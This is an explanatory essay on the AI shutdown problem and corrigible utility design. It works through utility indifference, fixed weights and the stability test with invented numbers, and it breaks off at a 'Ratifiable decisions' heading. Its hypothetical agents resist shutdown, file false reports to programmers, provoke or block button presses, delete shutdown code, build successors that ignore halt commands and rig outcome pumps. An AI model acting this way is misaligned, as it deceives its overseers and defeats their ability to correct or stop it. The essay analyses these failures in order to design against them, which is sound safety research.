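# Fixed-point problems in defining a corrigible utility function, and Pearl's do-operator as a proposed repair

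## The shutdown problem and the terms needed to state it

The shutdown problem is the engineering puzzle of designing an artificial agent that stops when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent a press, and does its job well the rest of the time. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states it in roughly those terms and credits it to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

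The paper calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with correction from outside. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any agents it builds behave the same way. Shutdown is the bluntest form of correction, so it is a convenient place to start. Soares and colleagues say at the start and end of the paper that they don't expect to use these methods to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents. They use the button as a toy model for correction in general, and they thought it quite likely that the eventual theory would look nothing like theirs.

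### Why an agent resists shutdown by default

The shutdown problem arises when an agent can predict its own shutdown and influence whether it happens. Plenty of software can't do this and stops when told to. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no representation of the people who could turn it off and no means of stopping them. The argument doesn't assume that the agent has a mind. Thornley uses "knows" and "wants" to mean "acts as if it knew" and "acts as if it wanted".

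The standard model of such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given the action. For example, an action with an even chance of yielding a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

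An agent with a harmless goal can still resist being shut down. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk from the previous year, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so every action that leads to its being off scores badly, and it will act to prevent that outcome. This resistance follows from the goal of playing chess, even though the designers never gave the robot a survival instinct.

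A simple example with invented numbers shows why a machine might disable its off switch. The machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone turns it off before it makes any clips, and otherwise it makes 100, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it disables the switch, it loses enough time to make 5 clips but is certain to make the other 95. The machine therefore disables the switch, and would do so whenever this lost it fewer than 20 clips.

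According to Omohundro, people might build expected-utility maximisers because agents with incoherent preferences lose out. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and a system able to inspect and edit itself has reason to remove such faults. That argument is contestable as a forecast of how real systems turn out, but the shutdown problem doesn't depend on it, since Thornley derives similar problems for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

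### Why added shutdown code is not enough

The obvious fix, a function that halts the machine after someone presses the shutdown button regardless of its utility function, fails once the agent can edit its own code. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains why.

A program P searches for ways to make paperclips. Its programmers add a shutdown function, producing a new program P'. The search routine in P' still scores actions by the number of paperclips they produce. If it models its own code accurately, it will predict that the shutdown function leads to fewer paperclips, and it will give a high score to deleting that function. In the example above, deletion is another way to get the 95. The agent may also have reason to hide the deletion, since programmers who noticed it would restore the function.

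Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* makes the same point using Gandhi as an example. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the future in which he has taken it by his current values. A paperclip maximiser likewise rejects edits that would leave it indifferent to paperclips. The article adds that a less capable agent may lack the skill to preserve its goals, even though it has an incentive to, because it may not understand what its own edits will do.

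An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to rewrite itself or build a successor, it would produce only agents that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is stable in what it values, because it builds only other paperclip maximisers. Arbital's *Reflective stability* contrasts it with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. A satisficer may approve building another satisficer, but it may equally approve building a maximiser, since that plan also reaches the threshold.

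P' fails this test. The programmers need a third program, P*, with an altered utility function under which keeping the shutdown function scores highest. The problem then becomes how to define the agent's utility, rather than how to write the code around the agent.

Two apparently simpler fixes face objections. The first is to block the agent's access to its own source code, but Omohundro expects a capable system to treat this as an obstacle to work around. It might, for instance, build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation. The second is to subtract utility for deception, blocking the shutdown button, and other listed behaviors. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have an incentive to influence its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" misses. They consider it a mistake to build an agent that runs such a search,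 even if the search fails.

A more serious alternative is to make the agent unsure of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that tries to serve a human but doesn't know how much its planned action is worth to her. If she switches it off only when the action would do harm, the robot does best by leaving the switch working, since it can learn from her decision whether the action is harmful. This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain of the action's value and the human less reliable, and it can reverse. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Soares and colleagues had raised a different worry a year earlier. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to learn what gives people internal satisfaction and to maximise that. It may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants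 work better and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to the learning rule, which is what needs correcting.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes an action, a1, makes an observation, o, and then takes a second action, a2. The observation includes whether anyone has pressed the button. The utility function U(a1, o, a2) may depend on all three.

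The agent solves this backwards. For each pair of first action and observation, it works out the second action that makes U largest; call that A2(a1, o). It then scores each first action by averaging over what it might observe:

E[U; a1] = Σ p(o; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o))

Here p(o; a1) is the probability of observation o after action a1, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The agent picks the first action with the highest total. Most of the difficulty comes from p(o; a1), because the first action can change the chance that the button is pressed. For example, the agent might cut a wire, reassure a programmer, or build a small arm to press the button.

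In this model, the agent observes whether the button has been pressed and then chooses a2, with shutting down as one of the options. The press does not force the agent to shut down. An agent whose utility function counts only paperclips would see the press and carry on, without needing to disable anything.

The model uses two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they include a button because they don't fully trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, is what the agent should pursue after the button is pressed. In the simplest version, U_S gives one fixed high number if the second action is a shutdown and one fixed low number if it isn't. The sizes of those numbers don't affect how U_S alone ranks the options, but they matter a great deal once U_S and U_N appear in the same formula.

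Defining U_S is a hard problem of its own. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling its heavy machinery, and it might have to stay active for days to dismantle the work safely. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, therefore separates the problem of finding a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely" from that of getting an agent to switch to it after the shutdown button is pressed, without any incentive to control the press. Work on the switch assumes a satisfactory U_S.

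### The five desiderata

The task, then, is to combine U_N and U_S into a single U. Soares and colleagues list five things it should do. In plain words:

1. After a press, U gives the agent reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent reason to build helpers and successors only so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
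5. In all other respects, the agent maximises U_N.

Desiderata 2 and 3 are in tension. If the agent expects more utility after a press than without one, it has reason to cause a press, and if it expects less, it has reason to prevent one. An incentive to cause a press can also be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something alarming so that its programmers press it. One family of proposals tries to make the two expected utilities equal by adding a correction term to U_S.

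Desideratum 4 is reflective stability applied to shutdown. Desideratum 5 requires the agent to be useful, since a machine that did nothing could easily satisfy the others. Thornley adds a commercial reason to care about usefulness: if developers can't have an agent that is both useful and easy to shut down, some will settle for one that is useful but hard to shut down.

The last two desiderata are also in tension. Making sure that every helper obeys the button takes time and effort, which lowers U_N. But an agent that put unlimited effort into this could squander its resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. The 2015 paper leaves open how much effort the agent should devote to it, and reports that no U was known to meet all five desiderata.

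### Policies, conditional probabilities and fixed points

A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, such as "press the button if the coin lands tails, otherwise leave it alone". In a one-step problem, a policy is an action. A randomised policy is a probability distribution over actions or policies, such as "leave the button alone with probability 0.7 and disable it with probability 0.3".

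A conditional probability is the probability of one event among only the cases where another event happens. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. Soares and colleagues give a small example of why this matters for a button. An agent watches a fair coin flip, and nobody presses the button. The probability of heads given no press is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads with no press still has probability 0.5, but tails with no press now has probability 0, so the probability of heads given no press is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1. The coin is still fair, but conditioning on "no press" now excludes every case where it lands tails. An agent that prefers heads and scores its plans only on the remaining cases will therefore see an advantage in building the arm.

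The last term is fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged. Traffic forecasts provide an everyday example. *The Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* (Bottom, Kachani and Perakis, 2006) describes drivers who hear a prediction of congestion on one road and all move to a smaller parallel road, so the first road flows freely and the forecast turns out wrong. The paper calls guidance consistent when the conditions it predicts are the ones drivers meet after reacting to it, so finding consistent guidance means finding a fixed point.

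Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast delay of d minutes deters enough drivers to make the actual delay 30 − d/2. A forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. A forecast of 20 produces a delay of 20, so 20 is the fixed point. Now suppose instead that all the drivers avoid the road if the forecast exceeds 15 minutes, which leaves no delay, and all take it otherwise, which causes a delay of 30. Then no forecast comes true. An agent that always takes the single best option can behave like these drivers, because a small change in a probability may switch it abruptly from one option to another.

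A closely related problem arises in machine learning. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict, such as a car navigation system. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces. A stable model isn't necessarily the best overall, since a different one might produce data that are easier to predict.

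The same construction applies to the shutdown button. Let q be the probability that the button is pressed. According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered an agent that weights U_S by q and U_N by 1 − q, and treats q as fixed while it looks for the best policy. Because q is fixed in this search, the agent should have nothing to gain from changing the probability of a press. But the policy it picks results in some probability of a press, and that probability has to equal q. If it does, the policy is called stable.

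The rest of the subject depends on two questions. The first is whether a policy can be optimal at the button probability it implies. The second is what changes if the agent's calculation uses Judea Pearl's do-operator, which treats the button as set from outside instead of as evidence about what might have led to a press.

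## Combining the two goals without looking for a fixed point

Three fairly simple ways of joining U_N and U_S avoid any search for a fixed point. They all start from the same sum. Let q(a1) be the probability of a press after the first action a1. An agent that earns U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does will score a1 as

E[U; a1] = (1 − q(a1)) · E[U_N | no press; a1] + q(a1) · E[U_S | press; a1]

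The agent's first action affects q(a1), so the agent can raise the total by shifting weight to whichever expectation is larger, even if it improves neither.

### Plain joining

The simplest proposal, which Arbital calls naive compounding, uses this sum unchanged, so U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. An agent with this utility function has a reason to keep its shutdown routine, because shutting down maximizes U after a press, but it also has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

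Soares and colleagues prove this for the simple U_S described earlier, which assigns a high value, c_high, to shutting down. In the sum, c_high is the utility the agent gets from a button press, and it can be too low or too high.

Their Theorem 1 covers the case where it is too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's normal work is worth 100 under U_N and that there is a 0.3 chance of a press. The agent could also spend 5 on a soothing but false report to its programmers, which would cut that chance to 0.1. If c_high is 50, honest work scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, and the false report scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5. The agent deceives its programmers, although U_N counts the report as a loss. In general, manipulation of this kind pays whenever

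c_high < v − p · χ / δ

Here v is the value of the manipulative action under U_N (95), p is the probability of no press if the agent behaves normally (0.7), χ is the utility lost by manipulating (5), and δ is how much manipulating lowers the chance of a press (0.2). The threshold in the example is 95 − 0.7 × 5 / 0.2 = 77.5.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. Suppose the agent could spend 5 on alarming its programmers, which would raise the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.5. If c_high is 150, normal work scores 70 + 45 = 115, and alarming them scores 47.5 + 75 = 122.5. The agent will provoke a press for any c_high above 112.5.

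Between 77.5 and 112.5, neither trick gains the agent more utility than it loses. This safe range shrinks as the loss from each trick gets smaller. If each trick loses the agent 1 instead of 5, the range runs from 95.5 to 102.5, and as the loss approaches zero, only 100 is safe. For this simple case, Soares and colleagues therefore set c_high to the largest U_N that the agent could get without a press, so that both branches are worth the same.

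That number is hard to find, and it changes over time. The programmers would have to know, while building the agent, how much U_N it will later be able to achieve. Suppose the agent in the example wins a contract that doubles the value of its work to 200, while c_high stays at 100. Honest work now scores 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the false report scores 0.9 × 195 + 0.1 × 100 = 185.5, so the agent again prefers to deceive people. A run of bad luck could have the opposite effect and make the agent prefer a press. A constant also can't account for the harm done by a helper that refuses to shut down, because that harm depends on what the agent built in its first step.

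The same fault appears wherever a reward depends on an event that the agent can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the people who arrive are old enough. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks for identification, and also if a human spot check, made 1 per cent of the time, finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. If only the door reward counted, the robot would give wristbands to people who look like adults. When the two rewards are added, it gives one to everybody, because this earns an expected 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for honest sorting. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow rewards to depend directly on an event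 only if it is "unriggable", meaning that the agent cannot change its probability, a condition that a shutdown button rarely meets.

### The correction term

Since no constant will keep the two branches equal, the next idea is to have the utility function calculate the right adjustment. This idea goes back to Armstrong's 2010 technical report *Utility indifference*, which shares its title with a later Arbital article. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful defection, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator first. But nobody could set that value by hand without knowing how much the AI valued defection. Armstrong's formula takes the utility of each world where some event happens, subtracts the average utility of those worlds, and adds the average utility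 of the worlds where it doesn't.

Soares and colleagues adapt this to the button. U is still U_N if nobody presses. After a press, it is U_S + f(a1), where

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The added term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the utility it expects under U_S also removes its reason to cause one.

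Whether the bonus makes a system accept shutdown depends on how it is calculated. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a cruder version, which gives a system that shuts down the reward it would otherwise have expected from the moment it reached the button. The system may still steer around the button, or turn itself into an agent that has no button, if it expects more reward from doing so. In Carey's example, it accepts shutdown only because avoiding the button would bring slightly less reward. Carey suggests comparing shutdown with the reward the system would get by avoiding it altogether.

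The definition of f looks circular. To compute E[U_S | press; a1], we have to know what the agent will do after a press. The agent will choose whatever maximises U, and U contains f, which is what we are trying to compute.

The circularity disappears because f depends only on the first action. By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a1) is a fixed number that U adds to every option. Suppose shutting down is worth 10 under U_S and carrying on is worth 0. The options score 70 and 60 if f is 60, and −190 and −200 if f is −200, so shutting down scores 10 more in both cases. One can therefore find the agent's second action after a press from U_S alone, use that action to compute the expectation, and compute f last. This also gives Theorem 3, that an agent that observes a press picks its second action exactly as a U_S-maximiser would. The agent therefore meets Desideratum 1, which requires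 it to shut down when told to.

The agent's score for a first action now follows in a few lines. If nobody presses, U is just U_N:

E[U | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

After a press, the two U_S terms cancel:

E[U | press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

Both branches have the same value, so it doesn't matter how the agent weights them:

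E[U; a1] = (1 − q(a1)) · E[U_N | no press; a1] + q(a1) · E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The derivation works only if a press and no press both have a nonzero probability after every first action. Otherwise, one of the conditional expectations is undefined. Armstrong's 2010 report raises the same difficulty. If the AI learned in advance that one outcome of the event was impossible, its correction would involve dividing zero by zero. This was one reason he suggested using a quantum measurement as the event.

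The probability of a press no longer affects an action's score. According to Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher E[U_N | no press], and won't sacrifice any of this value merely to make a press more or less likely. In the earlier example, honest work now scores 100 and the false report scores 95, however nervous the programmers are. Equivalently, by Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

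This is close to the target Armstrong (2015) sets in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. The agent should purely maximise one utility function before the change and another after it, and gain nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a version of this for an agent that acts over many steps and switches reward functions at a set time. With their correction, the robot at the concert can no longer gain at the door from the drinks it will sell later. It goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look like adults, and still serves anyone with a wristband.

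### No reason to keep successors shutdownable

An agent that acts as though nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent starting a construction project that must write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra work of making the machines halt on command would lower U_N by 1 unit, and that machines that keep running after a press would lower U_S by 1,000 units.

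| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S after a press | f(a1) | U_S + f(a1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the command. It expects to be better off even if the button is pressed, because f compensates for the whole loss of 1,000 and adds the unit of U_N the agent saved. By Theorem 6, the agent prefers one action to another if it is even slightly better under U_N, however much worse it is under U_S. The agent therefore wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour when rewriting its own code.

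Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in front of U_S and advises designers to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The argument, which it attributes to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, is about an earlier correction, equal to the best attainable U_N minus the best attainable U_S. Suppose an agent with that correction makes several choices in a row. If it doesn't build later values of the correction into its utility function, it will disapprove of its future self for using a different value. If it does, anything that does damage under U_S also raises the correction by the same amount, so the agent acts as though U_S didn't exist.

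Soares and colleagues think this failure is hard to avoid, because the correction was meant to make the agent behave exactly like a true U_N-maximiser that expects no press, and such an agent would leave out the halt command. Requiring the agent to purely maximise U_N before a press therefore conflicts directly with requiring it to keep its successors obedient. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that the correction can produce a suitably obedient agent, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the first actions that are best for U_N leave the agent able to obey afterwards, which excludes the heavy machinery case.

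The correction isn't secure in the agent's own code either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the later reward, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the correction, and they expect the agent would probably still behave as intended. Armstrong's version of the method, set out in *indifference utility functions*, instead compares presses that take effect with rare ones that fail. Soares and colleagues say this version avoids the failure with successors but still makes the agent act on false beliefs.

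### Managing the news

Under Theorem 4, the agent won't sacrifice utility to change the probability of a press, but it might still do so to change which events a press is correlated with. This makes a stranger failure possible.

In the earlier example of a fair coin and an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails, suppose U_N is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, the probability of heads given no press is 0.5, and the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, heads is certain given no press, and the score is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up to 5 units of U_N to do so.

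The coin still lands tails half the time, and the arm then presses the button and the agent shuts down. But the bonus in f is now 10, because that is the utility the agent could expect if nobody pressed, so the agent gets the same utility as if the coin had landed heads. The agent can therefore get as much utility in bad cases as in good ones by arranging for the button to be pressed in every bad case.

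Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of the 2015 paper, describes a version with a lottery ticket. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that will press the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ticket costs 1 unit of U_N and has a one in ten million chance of paying a million. The expected loss is 0.9 units. But the agent considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed. The ticket has won in all of them, so the agent scores the plan at 999,999, even though the plan makes its own shutdown almost certain. Fallenstein calls this an infinite improbability drive, because the agent acts as though it could make arbitrarily unlikely events happen. The more general name is an outcome pump.

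The agent can also have an incentive to remove an arm that presses the button. If an arm already presses it when the coin lands heads, the agent scores the situation at 0, because the button stays unpressed only on tails. Removing the arm brings the score back up to 5. Soares and colleagues are more worried about cases where people take the place of the arm. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down whenever it gets what it regards as very good news, it has reason to alter the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things go badly for it, so that somebody else presses the button.

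Armstrong's 2010 formula was meant for events like a quantum measurement, which an agent can't force to come out one way whenever its ticket loses, but it can easily control a button that way. Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had chosen it, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised as a policy of "managing the news". They suggest that replacing conditional probabilities with some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive, but leave the details to later work. They expect the failure with successors to be harder to fix.

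### Fixed weights

A way to restore the agent's concern for U_S is to drop the correction term and fix the weights instead. Arbital describes an agent that, until somebody presses the button, scores each action a as

0.75 · E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 · E[U_S | a, press]

The agent acts as if the chance of a button press were always 0.25, regardless of the true chance or how its actions affect it. It should then gain nothing by making a press more or less likely, but it should still take account of what happens after one.

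This works in the examples above. The false report to the programmers reduces U_N by 5 units, so it lowers the score by 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 with no offsetting gain. Software that halts on command scores 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 0 = 74.25, while software that ignores the command scores 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −175. The agent now has a reason to build obedient machinery, because U_S enters the sum with a plus sign and nothing cancels it. It will give up 1 unit of U_N for anything that raises U_S by more than 3 units.

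But each branch still conditions on whether the button is pressed, so the outcome pump still works. An agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if, and only if, the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every case where the button is not pressed, and the no-press branch always has a weight of 0.75, so the agent acts as if the ticket had a 0.75 chance of winning. If the true chance is one in a million, the prize is worth 1,000 units of U_N, and U_S takes no account of money, the ticket adds 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00075 to the score without the commitment and 750 with it. The commitment also raises the true probability of a press to 0.999999, but the weight on U_S stays at 0.25. Similarly, committing to press the button if, and only if, an asteroid hits the Earth would appear to the agent to protect the Earth.

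Arbital distinguishes this from the fault in plain joining. A plainly joined agent that sees a disaster coming may cause a button press because U_S rates the disaster less harshly than U_N does. With fixed weights, the agent gains nothing from the switch to U_S itself. It gains by making the U_N branch look better, because it has moved the disaster into the cases where somebody presses the button and U_N no longer counts. The corrected agent does something similar but goes further, since it treats the winning ticket as certain.

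Even without any trickery, fixed weights can make the agent prepare too much or too little for a press. Suppose a safeguard lowers U_N by 10 units and raises U_S by 40 units after a press. At the fixed weights it is worth −7.5 + 10 = 2.5, so the agent installs it. But if the true chance of a press is only 0.01, the safeguard is actually worth −9.9 + 0.4 = −9.5. A safeguard that lowers U_N by 10 and raises U_S by only 20 is worth −7.5 + 5 = −2.5 at the fixed weights, so the agent leaves it out, even if the true chance of a press is 0.9 and the safeguard is actually worth −1 + 18 = 17. Arbital raises a broader objection: an agent normally weights outcomes by its actual beliefs, and making an exception for one fixed probability could disrupt how it learns from evidence or keeps to its plans over time.

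Plain joining had the right weights, since it used the true probability of a press, but it rewarded the agent for changing that probability. The weight on U_S should equal the true probability and still give the agent no reason to change it. The programmers can't look this number up and write it in, because the probability of a press depends on what the agent decides, and what it decides depends on the weight.

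## Testing whether an action is optimal at the button probability it produces

One way out of this circle is to guess an action first and then check whether it is stable, meaning optimal at the press probability it produces. Arbital gives a simplified form of this idea of Olah and Taylor's, mainly to show how it fails. In this version, a candidate a0 is stable if it maximises, over all available actions a, the score

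V(a; a0) = P(no press | a0) · E[U_N | a, no press] + P(press | a0) · E[U_S | a, press]

The weight q is P(press | a0). It depends only on the candidate action a0, so it stays fixed while the agent evaluates the alternatives, and only the two expectations change.

We can see the effect of this in the earlier choice between honest work (worth 100, with a press probability of 0.3) and a false report to the programmers (worth 95, with a press probability of 0.1). Shutting down is again worth 50.

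| Candidate a0 | q | Score of honest work | Score of false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 85 | 81.5 |
| False report | 0.1 | 95 | 90.5 |

Honest work has the higher score in both rows, so only honest work is stable. A plainly joined agent would score each action at its own press probability, getting 85 for honest work and 90.5 for the false report, so it would lie. The stability test compares scores only within a row, where both actions have the same q, so making a press less likely doesn't raise an action's score.

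The test also avoids the main fault of fixed weights. In *Translation counterfactual*, Armstrong imagines an AI whose action raises the probability of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. An agent that treats the probability as fixed keeps acting as if it were 1/2. Under the stability test, the action passes only if it is still the best one with a weight of 3/4 on U_S. The safeguard that lowered U_N by 10 units and raised U_S by 40 is now correctly valued at −9.5 if the true chance of a press is 0.01, so the agent leaves it out. The agent still cares whether its successors halt on command. If the choice of software doesn't affect q, the agent prefers machinery that halts on command to machinery that ignores the command whenever q is above 1/1,001.

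### A decision rule with no single ranking

An ordinary utility function gives each action one expected utility, so the agent can rank a finite list of actions, and at least one will come first. In the stability test, an action's score depends on which action is the candidate. Honest work, for example, scores 85 when it is the candidate and 95 when the false report is. Three candidates therefore give three rankings, and an action is stable only if it comes first in the ranking where it is the candidate.

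*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the post in which Taylor sets out Olah's idea, defines this test using two actions. The first sets the probability that the button is pressed, and the second varies while that probability stays fixed. The first action is optimal if no alternative scores higher than it does at that probability. The objective therefore depends on the action being tested.

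This is why Arbital calls both the rule and fixed weights an "ad-hoc hack" and suspects the rule may not be reflectively stable. An agent that uses the stability test has no single score for judging an edit to the test, so its designers would need a separate argument that it would not change the test.

### The asteroid

A more immediate problem is that there may be no stable action. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 0.99 probability of hitting the Earth. The agent can't deflect the asteroid, but it can take control of the button. If it leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with probability 0.10, whether or not the asteroid hits. The agent could instead commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, or only if it misses.

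Arbital describes what happens next in words and fairly rough numbers. The utilities and scores below are a reconstruction in which U_N and U_S both equal 1 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it strikes.

| Action | Press probability it produces | E[U_N] given no press | E[U_S] given a press | Score at weight q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Press only if it strikes | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 1 − q |
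| Press only if it misses | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | q |

Testing each action at the press probability it produces gives the following scores.

| Candidate | q | Leave alone | Press only if it strikes | Press only if it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.10 | 0.01 | **0.90** | 0.10 |
| Press only if it strikes | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.99** |
| Press only if it misses | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.99** | 0.01 |

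Suppose the agent starts by leaving the button alone, so q is 0.10. At that value, its best action is to press only if the asteroid strikes, because the asteroid then misses in every case without a press, and those cases have a weight of 0.90. But a strike is nearly certain, so this commitment raises the probability of a press to 0.99. Cases with a press now have nearly all the weight, so the agent does better by pressing only if the asteroid misses. That lowers the probability of a press to 0.01, and pressing only if the asteroid strikes becomes the better action again. The agent keeps switching between these two commitments, and none of the three actions is stable.

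The agent is using the button as an outcome pump again. Pressing the button only if the asteroid strikes raises the expected U_N given no press from 0.01 to 1, but lowers the true probability of no press from 0.90 to 0.01. Armstrong points out in *All the indifference designs* that an agent of this kind ignores this fall in probability.

Each action scores exactly 0.01, the true chance that the asteroid misses, when evaluated at its own press probability. The weights and the expectations then come from the same action, so the weighted sum is that action's ordinary expected utility, and nothing the agent does to the button affects the asteroid. An agent that compared these three scores would be indifferent. The inflated score of 0.90 or 0.99 appears only when the agent scores one action with the press probability of another, as the stability test requires.

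### When the shutdown utility ignores the asteroid

The cycle depends on Arbital's implicit assumption that U_S also assigns lower utility to a strike. Suppose instead that U_S is 0 whether or not the asteroid strikes. At q = 0.99, leaving the button alone scores 0.0001, pressing only if the asteroid strikes scores 0.01, and pressing only if it misses scores 0. Pressing only if it strikes is now stable. The simplest U_S, which depends only on whether the agent shuts down, has this effect.

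The cycle returns even if U_S places only a little weight on whether the asteroid strikes. If a miss is worth k under U_S and 1 under U_N, pressing only if the asteroid strikes is stable when k is at most 1/99, and pressing only if it misses is stable when k is at least 99. No action is stable between those values, so the cycle still occurs at k = 1/20.

A stable action can still be a bad one. With an indifferent U_S, a plan can pass the test even if it does nothing about the asteroid and makes the agent's own shutdown 99 per cent likely. When there is no fixed point, the designers can at least tell that something is wrong, but here the test returns the outcome pump as its answer, without any such warning.

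### When a stable action must exist

Fixing the outcome pump problem wouldn't guarantee an answer, because there may be no stable action even if the agent can't tie the button to outside events. In an invented example, an agent can work or stop. Working is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, and stopping is worth 0 under U_N and 10 under U_S. The programmers dislike the work, so they press the button with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.1 if it stops. If working is the candidate, q is 0.9, so working scores 1 and stopping scores 9. If stopping is the candidate, q is 0.1, so working scores 9 and stopping scores 1. Neither action is stable, because each scores lower than the other at the probability it produces. Taylor's post contains a shutdown game with four possible actions, none of which is stable on its own.

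In this example, working is better when the press probability q is below 0.5, and stopping is better when q is above 0.5. But working results in a q above 0.5 and stopping results in a q below 0.5, so neither action is optimal at the probability it produces.

Given a finite list of actions, at least one is guaranteed to be stable, meaning optimal at the button probability q it produces, if either of two conditions holds. The first is that no action changes q. If a timer presses the button with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does, every action is scored with the same weights, and whichever scores highest is stable. The second is that the same action is best at every q, because it is then also best at the q it produces.

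Checking for an action that is always best is fairly easy, because the gap between two actions' scores is linear in q. If an action is at least as good as its rivals at the lowest and highest press probabilities that any available action can produce, it is at least as good everywhere in between. Honest work passes this check against the false report, with a lead of 4.5 at q = 0.1 and 3.5 at q = 0.3. An action also passes if it is best both under U_N without a press and under U_S after one, but an agent with two different goals will often have no such action.

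Neither condition removes the outcome pump. In the earlier fair-coin example, suppose heads is worth 10 under U_N and U_S does not depend on the coin. The agent can leave the button to a device that presses it at random half the time, or press it only on tails. The probability of a press is 0.5 in both cases, so a stable action must exist. Leaving the button to the device scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and pressing on tails scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so pressing on tails is the stable action.

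There can also be more than one stable action. In the example of the agent that can work or stop, the programmers might find the work reassuring and press with probability 0.1 if the agent works, but be alarmed by a sudden stop and press with probability 0.9 if it stops. If stopping is worth 6 after a press, working scores 9 and stopping 0.6 at q = 0.1, while stopping scores 5.4 and working 1 at q = 0.9. Both actions are therefore stable, and the test doesn't determine which one the agent should take. The designers could tell the agent to take the one with the higher score, but it would then be comparing actions at different press probabilities, which is how the plainly joined agent came to prefer the false report.

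### Ratifiable decisions

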